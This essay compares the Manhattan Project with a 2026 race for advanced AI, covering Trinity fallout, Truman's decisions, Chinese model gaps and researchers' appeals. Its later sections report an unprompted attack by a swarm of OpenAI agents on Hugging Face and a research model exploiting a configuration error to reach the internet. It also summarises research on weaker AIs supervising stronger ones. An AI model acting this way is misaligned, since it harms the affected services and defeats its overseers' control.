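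German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer recalled that Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control.

### The explosion

The bomb exploded at about half past five, on top of a 100-foot steel tower. Many of the scientists had expected a much smaller explosion, and most people in a betting pool on the yield chose low numbers. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons of TNT, which he had picked only because the low numbers were gone. Fermi dropped scraps of paper from about six feet as the blast wave passed. They moved about two and a half metres, from which he estimated a yield of 10,000 tons.

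| Estimate | Tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, most probable yield, 10 July 1945 | 4,000 |
| Fermi's paper scraps | 10,000 |
| Groves to Stimson, 18 July 1945 | 15,000 to 20,000, or more |
| First chemical analysis of the debris | About 18,000 |
| Department of Energy, official figure | 21,000 |
| Los Alamos, latest assessment, reported in 2021 | 24,800, give or take 2,000 |

The latest figure comes from more precise measurements of isotopes in the debris. It exceeds the 20,000-ton maximum yield that the laboratory's safety planning covered.

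### The people downwind

Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned before the test of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed them. The laboratory's doctors drew up a plan for monitoring and evacuation, and James Nolan took it to Groves. By Nolan's account, summarised by the National Security Archive (2024), Groves asked him whether he was a "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper chain. An evacuation might attract reporters and expose the project. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, eventually persuaded Groves to approve the plan, and Groves's fear of lawsuits probably helped.

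The Army stationed about 140 soldiers near the site with vehicles, tents and enough supplies for 450 people for two days. It did not warn the residents. Oppenheimer agreed that evacuation would be necessary if people's total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, the unit then used for radiation. The safety standard at the time was 0.1 roentgen a day, so residents could receive 600 days' allowance before anyone moved them. (The National Security Archive calls the threshold about 50 times the daily limit, which is a mistake in arithmetic.)

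A week before the test, advisers had told Oppenheimer that a wind blowing south would be safest because there were no towns nearby in that direction. On 16 July the cloud drifted north and north-east. Arthur Breslow, one of the radiation monitors, had left his respirator behind and breathed through a slice of bread as he drove through the dust to find a working radio. When he found one, he heard that an evacuation might begin soon. The radiation readings then fell, and at about one o'clock the monitors' chief sent the evacuation troops away.

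Warren told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test be held at least 150 miles from the nearest inhabitants. He was franker in a private letter to Nolan, calling it a "narrow escape" and writing that many people would have died if the wind had been steady, as planned. The winds that morning were light and variable, so the unsettled weather that nearly stopped the test may have saved lives by spreading the dust more thinly.

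Army agents had mapped everyone living within forty miles, but they missed several ranch families, including the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near a canyon where monitors found some of the highest readings. Mr Ratliff later said that the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for days. Louis Hempelmann, the head of the laboratory's medical group, estimated that the family received 47 roentgens in two weeks, against an allowable 1.4. That was below the evacuation threshold, so the plan would not have required moving them even if the Army had known they were there. Doctors visited them several times and found them in good health, but apparently never mentioned the risk. Hempelmann said years afterwards that a few people had probably been overexposed but could not prove it, and "we just assumed we got away with it".

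A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control found that radiation in some public areas after the Trinity test had reached 10,000 times the level allowed today. The researchers did not estimate how many people it harmed, because they knew too little about what residents had breathed, eaten and drunk. The National Cancer Institute later attributed 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the fallout, but only 0.3 percent of all cancers. History News Network's *Cancer Cases Likely in Those Exposed to New Mexico Atomic Test* reports that the exact number of cases is unknown, partly because nobody kept complete cancer records in the first decades. The federal compensation law of 1990 covered people exposed to later tests elsewhere but left out New Mexico, and still did in July 2024.

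Testing on 16 July rather than the 18th probably made little difference to these families, who were left unprotected more because of secrecy than because of the timetable. The high threshold, the incomplete survey and the decision not to warn anyone would have been the same on any date.

### Truman at Potsdam

Within hours of the test, Stimson received a telegram at Potsdam disguised as news of a medical operation. Groves's full report reached him on 21 July, and he took it straight to the President. Wellerstein quotes Stimson's diary, in which Truman says the report gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence". Churchill thought Truman "a changed man" in the talks with the Russians.

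On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram giving the dates when bombs would be ready. Truman was delighted and said it gave him his cue for a public warning to Japan. The Army issued its bombing order the next day, signed by Thomas Handy as acting chief of staff while George Marshall was at Potsdam. The text, in the Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, lists Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets. The order covered the first bomb and every later one, so the Army needed no further permission for Nagasaki. Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* points out that the order did not mention military objectives or sparing civilians.

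The warning, the Potsdam Declaration, came out on 26 July, a day after the order. It threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention a new weapon. Truman later said he had warned Japan. Ord fairly objects that Japan's leaders could not make an informed choice without knowing what they faced. American bombers had already burned down most of Japan's large cities, so the leaders learned nothing new from a threat of destruction.

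### What Truman decided

Truman later claimed full responsibility. In a speech he drafted for a journalists' dinner in December 1945, he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made it at Potsdam. But Not Even Past points out that there is very little evidence from the time that he did more than let existing plans go ahead.

| Date | Event | Truman's part |
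|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Most of the uranium bomb leaves Los Alamos | None |
| 24 July | Stimson asks again to keep Kyoto off the target list | Agrees emphatically |
| 25 July | The Army issues the bombing order | No written order from him, and no objection |
| 26 July | The Allies publish the Potsdam Declaration | Issues the warning |
| 6 August | Hiroshima | On his way home by sea |
| 9 August | Nagasaki | No separate decision |
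| 10 August | The Army reports that another bomb is nearly ready | Forbids its use without his authority |

Kyoto, the old imperial capital, was Groves's preferred target. Stimson argued that destroying it would embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Soviet Union. Truman seems to have understood the argument differently. Although Hiroshima was full of civilians, he wrote in his diary for 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one".

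Wellerstein thinks Truman meant what he wrote in this entry, though most scholars have not taken it at face value and some have read it as Truman deceiving himself or writing for posterity. In Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein argues that Truman probably took the discussion of Kyoto as a choice between a city and a military base, and learned the truth only on 8 August. He adds that Truman had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki, which was already under way by then. A Wellerstein review in Publishers Weekly mentions as further evidence that Stimson's notes on his briefings never record telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement of a bombing named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

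Some evidence counts against this view. On 6 June Stimson had brought Truman the Interim Committee's advice to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. If Stimson described it accurately, Truman had reason to know that families would die. The evidence on Nagasaki fits Wellerstein's view better. The telegram that Truman saw on 24 July covered only the tested plutonium type, with one bomb ready around 6 August and the next around 24 August, so he might easily have expected a gap of weeks between attacks. Wellerstein's case is therefore plausible for Hiroshima and somewhat stronger for Nagasaki. If it is correct, Truman never asked the simplest question about the target, although he had several weeks to do so.

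The clearest decision was to pause the atomic bombing after both attacks. On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next plutonium bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. He said that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the pause, but the documents show that he was doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

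The order of 25 July let the Army use atomic bombs as they became ready, but after 10 August it needed Truman's permission. He was still considering a third atomic attack on 14 August, hours before he heard that Japan had surrendered, according to a British telegram described in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

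### The dead

Nobody knows exactly how many people the two bombs killed. The Hiroshima figures below are Ord's. He estimates that about 60 percent as many people died at Nagasaki, because the location was less suitable for an attack. The Nagasaki figures in the table are 60 percent of the Hiroshima figures for each period.

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths | 70,000 | About 42,000 | About 112,000 |
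| Deaths within five months | 140,000 | About 84,000 | About 224,000 |
| Deaths within five years | 200,000 | About 120,000 | About 320,000 |

A reasonable range for deaths by the end of 1945 is therefore about 110,000 to 220,000. The five-year totals are less certain because it is harder to tell which later deaths the bombs caused.

Conventional bombing had already killed on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, and Ord puts the total killed by conventional raids on Japan at 400,000. This helps explain why so few officials objected to bombing a city. According to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015), Marshall is the only high-level official whose doubts about using the bomb on cities are on record from before Hiroshima.

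### Why Japan surrendered

The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima and invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bomb. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if the emperor could keep his position. The emperor accepted the Allies' terms on 14 August. Some army officers attempted a coup to stop the announcement of the surrender, but they failed.

These events came so close together that historians cannot easily separate their effects. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has argued that the Soviet attack mattered more, because Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate a better peace. Richard Frank gives more weight to the bomb, which the emperor mentioned in his surrender broadcast. Ord thinks it unclear whether, without the bomb, the Soviet invasion would have been enough to bring about surrender or would have happened when it did. The two shocks may well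 have worked together. The bomb made it harder to believe that Japan could win concessions by inflicting heavy losses on an invading army, and the Soviet attack ended the hope of mediation.

Truman did not have to choose between bombing and invading in early August, because the landing on Kyushu was not due until 1 November, twelve weeks after Hiroshima. Defenders of the bombings are probably right that an invasion would have killed many more people than the bombs did, but this does not settle whether the bombs were necessary. Truman could have waited for the effect of the Soviet attack, offered to keep the emperor, or continued the blockade. However, people were dying every day in China, South-East Asia and Japan's own burning cities, and nobody could promise that Japan would give in. The second bomb is harder to justify than the first, because Japan's government had only three days to respond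 to Hiroshima and the US Army set that interval without asking the President.

Ord also argues that an invasion seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, a phrase that he says Roosevelt used by mistake in January 1943. He cites Roosevelt's later story, taken from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, that the words "popped into my mind" as he spoke. The story is doubtful because Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed the demand in private. Even if it were true, it would not explain the policy in 1945, because the Allies had two and a half years to change the wording and deliberately left any promise about the emperor out of the Potsdam Declaration. They let the emperor stay on his throne after the surrender, so they would have given up little by explicitly offering this in July, though the offer might not have satisfied Japan's army.

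## Comparing the race for the bomb with the race for advanced AI

The Americans started work on the bomb because they feared Germany, and dropped it on Japan, which never came close to building one. Haydn Belfield thinks experts could make a similar mistake about AI. His argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has five steps:

1. Between 1939 and 1942, leading scientists believed that a hostile power might soon have a decisive weapon.
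2. They therefore urged their governments to build it first, and did much of the work themselves.
3. They were wrong about the rival, because Germany decided in June 1942 not to make a serious attempt.
4. The American sprint therefore deterred nobody. It brought nuclear weapons forward, including the Soviet ones, which drew on stolen American work.
5. AI experts could misjudge a rival in the same way, so they should examine the evidence carefully before they urge or join a sprint.

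Belfield's other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to a 1961 intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union had four and the United States about forty. By then the United States had rushed to build its own, and Belfield blames that rush for hastening a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

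These cases show that experts can overestimate a rival, but not how often they do. Experts can also underestimate a rival. After the war, American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came.

Ord thinks that racing Hitler was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, because the worst outcome was a Germany with the only atomic bombs. Belfield agrees that it was reasonable in 1942. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Ord's reasoning can justify racing even if the rival turns out not to be racing, whereas Belfield wants governments to get better information before they commit to a race.

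Ord also shows why better information might not slow a race. Information slows a race only when it shows that the rival is far behind or has given up. Before 1942, accurate news of the German project would probably have made the Americans hurry. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own work if they had learned in 1942 what the Americans were building. Ignorance can also speed up a race. In 1943, afraid that Germany might scatter radioactive poisons, American scientists began working out which isotopes would make the best poisons for their own side. They stopped when further analysis made a German attack look unlikely.

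### Which premises could carry over

Fear of a rival is already part of the debate about AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

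Fear of Germany started the American bomb programme, whereas fear of China serves mostly as an argument against slowing American AI companies down. The companies would be competing with one another even if China had no AI industry, but governments would find it easier to restrain them if the fear of China turned out to be mistaken.

The fourth step depends on what people think the danger is. Frisch and Peierls argued that a British bomb could deter Germany from using one. Their reasoning applies to AI fairly well if the main worry is a hostile government using obedient AI for war or repression. It applies badly if the main worry is AI that its own developers cannot control, because such a system would be dangerous whoever built it, and building a second one would not deter the first. People who disagree about racing China often also disagree about which danger is the main one.

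According to Hatz, most scholars avoid calling the competition to develop advanced AI an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Some study it as a "technology race" instead. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched. In that model, investing in safety can even raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

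### How far behind Chinese developers are

In 1942, no American had seen a German reactor. Today, anyone with enough computing power can test many leading Chinese AI models, because the companies that develop them release them as open-weight models, with parameters that are free to download.

Several organisations published such tests in 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested two Chinese models only on cyberattacks. The research group Epoch AI (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot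 AI. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of scores on LiveBench, a public set of questions and tasks.

| Evaluator | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | 4 months behind closed models, on average since January |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks |
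| UK AISI / CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Score 3 percent lower than the best US model |

A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's evaluation, the strongest American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3 to the power 2.3), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

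CAISI and Epoch may also agree more than their figures suggest. Epoch compares the gap it found to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and CAISI found that DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5.

The 3 percent in Bloomberg's analysis is harder to interpret. It compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and a small difference near the top of a scale may correspond to a large difference on harder problems. Public tests can also overstate a model's ability. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind, but it did worse on tests that the company had not reported, including private tests that no outside developer could have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often run Chinese models through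 outside providers, which may make the models perform worse.

The engineer Missy Cummings, whom Belfield cites, has warned that a country could fake progress in AI and frighten others into spending heavily to match it. Officials who relied on DeepSeek's figures, which were not fake, would have believed the rival was six months closer than CAISI found. Independent testing corrected the error within weeks, but the Allies had no comparable check in 1942.

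It is less clear whether the gap is growing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so it has narrowed on those tasks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the general gap between open and closed models has widened slightly since October 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) take effect.

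On this evidence, American developers do have rivals in the race. Chinese companies make strong models and follow within a year. But a company that learns from American models through distillation depends partly on American progress, much as the Soviet bomb programme did. If the leaders slowed down, such a company would probably slow down too.

### What Beijing intends

Tests of released models cannot show what a government intends or what its laboratories keep secret. The dispute is over whether China's leaders have made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a national goal. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

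Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company aims to build AGI. In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

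The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 suggests otherwise. It is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and everyday life, and it sets adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argues that many American claims about China's advantages mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. She thinks anxiety about losing leads people to pick out evidence that confirms their fears.

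Published documents suggest that Beijing wants to lead in AI and use it widely, but they do not show a state-run sprint to AGI. This is weak reassurance, since no published document in 1943 would have revealed Oak Ridge either. A secret Chinese project would still need vast amounts of chips and electricity and many of the country's best researchers, all of which foreign governments could look for. They could also check whether researchers had stopped publishing, which is how Georgy Flerov deduced that the American bomb programme existed.

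An analyst in Washington today knows much more about China's abilities than Arthur Compton knew about Germany's, but perhaps not much more about its decisions. Compton wrongly assumed that a country able to start a bomb programme had started one, and it is still tempting to infer a country's decisions from its abilities.

### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence first. Companies that build AI, cloud services and data centres would receive multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. Groves had obtained a similar rating for the bomb project in September 1942. The recommendation itself did not cite any Chinese programme of this kind.

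Others use the name more loosely. In a social media post, the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. In his November 2025 order launching the "Genesis Mission", President Trump compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, using federal data and laboratories.

Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied to the Department of Energy that the original project was a warning and not a model. It argues that secrecy and national rivalry damaged science and democracy, and that scientists kept working in the name of a German threat that had largely disappeared. The German threat had largely disappeared, but American leaders did not know this while they were building the plants. The article makes a stronger point when it asks what winning would mean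 if the technology endangers the winner.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, object to an AI Manhattan Project on strategic grounds. They argue that it assumes rivals will accept lasting American dominance, when they are more likely to try to prevent it. A rival could steal the work, sabotage it or attack the data centres. Their alternative, as Hatz describes it, is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country tries to dominate alone because each knows that others could disable its AI infrastructure.

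The history supports part of this objection. Secrecy limited Germany's reaction, and although Germany saw signs that the Americans were working on a bomb, by Ord's account these sped up its own project only slightly. The Soviet Union knew much more, but it was an ally and chose to spy. A project that Congress debated and funded in public would have neither protection. But the objection also applies to private companies. A government that feared American superintelligence would have almost as much reason to sabotage a company close to building it, so leaving the work to the private sector would not remove the danger.

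### Comparing the spending

The US bomb programme cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944, its most expensive year. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to an article in Tom's Hardware. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, so the total is probably a little low.

If US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, then

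$725 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.3 percent

which is nearly six times the bomb's share in 1944. It is also three times the cost of the entire bomb programme, which Ord puts at 0.75 percent of one year's GDP.

The two figures count different things, and the differences do not all point the same way:

- The companies' total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, so some of it has nothing to do with advanced AI.
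- It leaves out other companies that build data centres or train models.
- It excludes most running costs, such as salaries and electricity. The bomb figure includes them, and about a third of the programme's money went on operations.
- It covers four companies that partly duplicate one another's work, while the bomb programme was a single project.
- The companies expect to earn the money back from customers.

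The first difference could matter most, but it would have to be very large to reverse the result. A sprint costing 0.4 percent of GDP today would come to about $128 billion a year, so the bomb would have been the bigger effort only if less than 18 percent of the four companies' spending were for AI. This is hard to believe, because the Epoch Brief reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and those companies have built mostly for AI since then.

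American companies are already spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project without a government programme. A national project would therefore mainly change who controlled the work, how secret it was, and whether rival companies had to pool their researchers and chips, rather than how much money was available. The Army's takeover of the bomb project in 1942 brought similar changes, but it also brought new funding.

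### Leaks and lead time

Ord concludes that research on AI safety has to go on alongside research on capabilities. Some people have proposed instead that developers build powerful AI first and do the safety work just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord expects an AI laboratory's key ideas to leak as quickly as those of the bomb programme did, within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the laboratory would have almost no time to pause for safety.

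Ord's conclusion is sound, but the leak times alone do not prove it. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because they also needed uranium, reactors and factories. The delay for the hydrogen bomb was shorter. Ord dates the American one to 1952 and the Soviet one to 1953, or 1955 if the 1953 device does not count because most of its power came from fission.

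Chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium in AI, and a shortage of them could hold a rival back even if it knew how a model worked. However, a thief who copied the weights of a finished model would have the product itself and could run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The Soviets still had to build a bomb after stealing the plans. An AI developer could therefore have more time before a rival catches up than Ord's figures suggest, or much less, depending on whether the rival gets the ideas or the model.

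Ord notes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, perhaps because so many educated people in the West sympathised with communism. He suspects that other convictions, such as a belief in openness, could have a similar effect on people in AI.

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead. If it stops improving its models, a rival catches up in six months. If it works at half speed, the rival catches up in twelve months, and the developer does six months' worth of capability work in that time. Either way, the developer can fall six months behind its original schedule before it loses the lead. Amodei's limit on slowing down works this way, and it assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. Leaks and distillation make that assumption doubtful.

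The gap between closed and open-weight models also determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI estimates that they have 4 to 7 months before anyone can download a model with the hacking skills of today's closed models but without the safeguards. This estimate may not hold for the newest closed models, because two released in April 2026 made unusually large jumps, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule.

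### Developers who check their own risks

The physicists who calculated in 1942 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere also wanted the bomb to work, and nobody outside the project checked their work. AI companies are in a similar position when they judge whether their own systems could escape control, and they also have competitors and investors to consider.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2025 that companies should have to calculate this risk before they build such a system. He and three students called the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI the "Compton constant". Their paper *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* examines one method of keeping control, in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They had models of different strengths play four games, including a debate and a search for malicious code hidden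 in a program, and measured how often the weaker side succeeded as the gap in ability grew. They estimated that if a system were 400 points stronger than its supervisor on the scale used to rate chess players, where 400 points means odds of ten to one, supervision would succeed about half the time in the best game and much less often in the others. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to AGI above 90 percent.

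This number is much less certain than the physicists' conclusion about the atmosphere, which rested on known physical laws. Nobody has comparable laws for AI. The games cover one method of control, and inferring the loss of control of a real system from the loss of a game requires several further assumptions. Other researchers could make different assumptions and get a very different number.

The proposal could still be useful if companies published their assumptions so that outsiders could challenge them. Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate of the actual risk, so a company following his example would need to announce its own limit before knowing whether its model would pass.

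Governments now do some outside checking of AI models. For the Kimi K3 study, British and American testers ran closed American models with the safeguards switched off to find the limits of what the models could do. No outsider had that kind of access to Oppenheimer's group. But the testers measured skill at cyberattacks, which is much easier to measure than the chance of losing control of an AI.

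The testers of Kimi K3 also had little time. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could withdraw it. The testers had eleven days before the planned release of the weights, whereas the bomb's physicists had three years to ask for a second opinion. On 23 July, the testers reported that the model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. They called their results preliminary, and based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

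## Comparing the scientists' appeals with those of AI researchers

The Chicago scientists' Franck Report is dated 56 days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Szilard's final petition is dated 20 days before it. Neither changed what the government did. The AI researchers and executives who made appeals in 2026 had advantages the physicists lacked. They wrote in public, some of them ran the companies they wanted to slow down, and no army had set a date for the event they feared. By early December one company had delayed its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive was still asking for a law that would bind the other companies.

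### The appeals of July, September and November 2026

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed on the first day, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they turned to a government because they thought no company or country could slow this research alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi describes the request as preparation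 for later coordination.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should start slowing down immediately, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

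His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to their speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and submit it to independent tests. The government could then block it. Companies would let evaluators in, and would have to reach set safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before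 using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### The same questions for 1945 and 2026

| | Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | Szilard's petition, 17 July 1945 | Employees' letter, 28 July 2026 | Amodei's first essay, 12 September 2026 |
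|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before use | 56 days | 20 days | No single date | 6 to 12 months before the swarm he feared |
| Who could read it | A few officials | Army officers and Stimson's staff | Anyone | Anyone |
| Request | No surprise attack on Japan | No use unless Japan had refused published terms | Prepare the means to slow down | Slow down, with evaluators inside companies |
| Could the authors withhold their work? | Yes, but with little effect | Yes, but with little effect | Yes, by resigning or refusing | Yes, at one company |
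| What followed | Officials kept to their plan | Stimson's staff filed it | A congressman endorsed it within a week | Rivals agreed in principle, and Anthropic delayed a model |

The intervals for 1945 are easy to count because the bombing of Hiroshima was a single event. AI has no equivalent date, because companies release one model after another and millions of people already use them. The nearest substitute is Amodei's forecast. If he is right, he wrote roughly three to six times as far ahead of the danger as Franck's committee did. But expert forecasts can be wrong, and Germany never dropped the atomic bombs that Arthur Compton warned it might drop in 1943. The AI appeals could also count as late, because they came after the July attack.

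More time might not have helped the physicists, since Bohr, Bush and Conant made their case at least ten months before Hiroshima and also failed.

The appeals differed more clearly in how public they were. Truman never saw Szilard's petition, and its signers could not ask newspapers or Congress for support. By contrast, in *STATEMENT* (2026), Gottheimer, a member of Congress from New Jersey, endorsed the employees' letter seven days after it appeared and called for mandatory rules. By then more than 1,300 people had signed. Some signers still felt they had something to lose. The copy of the first day's list that akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, almost a quarter of the total.

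The letter's wording, which Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague, probably helped it attract executives. Szilard similarly softened his petition to win more signatures, but the final version still specified conditions under which the President should not use a particular weapon. A government could support everything in the employees' letter without slowing any company down. Amodei's proposals are much more specific, and fewer people have committed to them.

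### Who could stop work

By June 1945 the Chicago scientists had little work left to withhold, because Oak Ridge and Hanford were already producing bomb material. Even a strike by the whole Metallurgical Laboratory would probably have delayed the bombing of Hiroshima by no more than a few days. Scientists at Los Alamos could have delayed the plutonium bomb, but Oppenheimer did not let the petition circulate there.

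AI researchers are in a stronger position than the scientists were because their companies are still developing the systems they worry about. A thousand experienced employees who refused to work on automated research could slow a company down. One employee who resigns has less effect, since the others carry on and a rival may hire the person who left. Amodei can do more than either because he can order a delay himself.

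He cannot order one at OpenAI, however. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race:

- If both slow down, each gains 3.
- If both race, each gains 1.
- If only one slows down, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4.

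Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and gain 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have gained by slowing down. A law can change this result by penalizing racing. Altman seems to have had this problem in mind. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that, shortly before Amodei's first essay, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried its competitors would not want to coordinate.

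No other American organisation was building a bomb, so if the physicists had persuaded Truman to postpone the attack, no American competitor would have carried it out instead. Nobody has comparable authority over the world's AI developers.

Companies that try to solve the problem by agreement may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, published in November by three lawyers (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), advises companies on how to reduce this risk. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

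### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart on 23 October.

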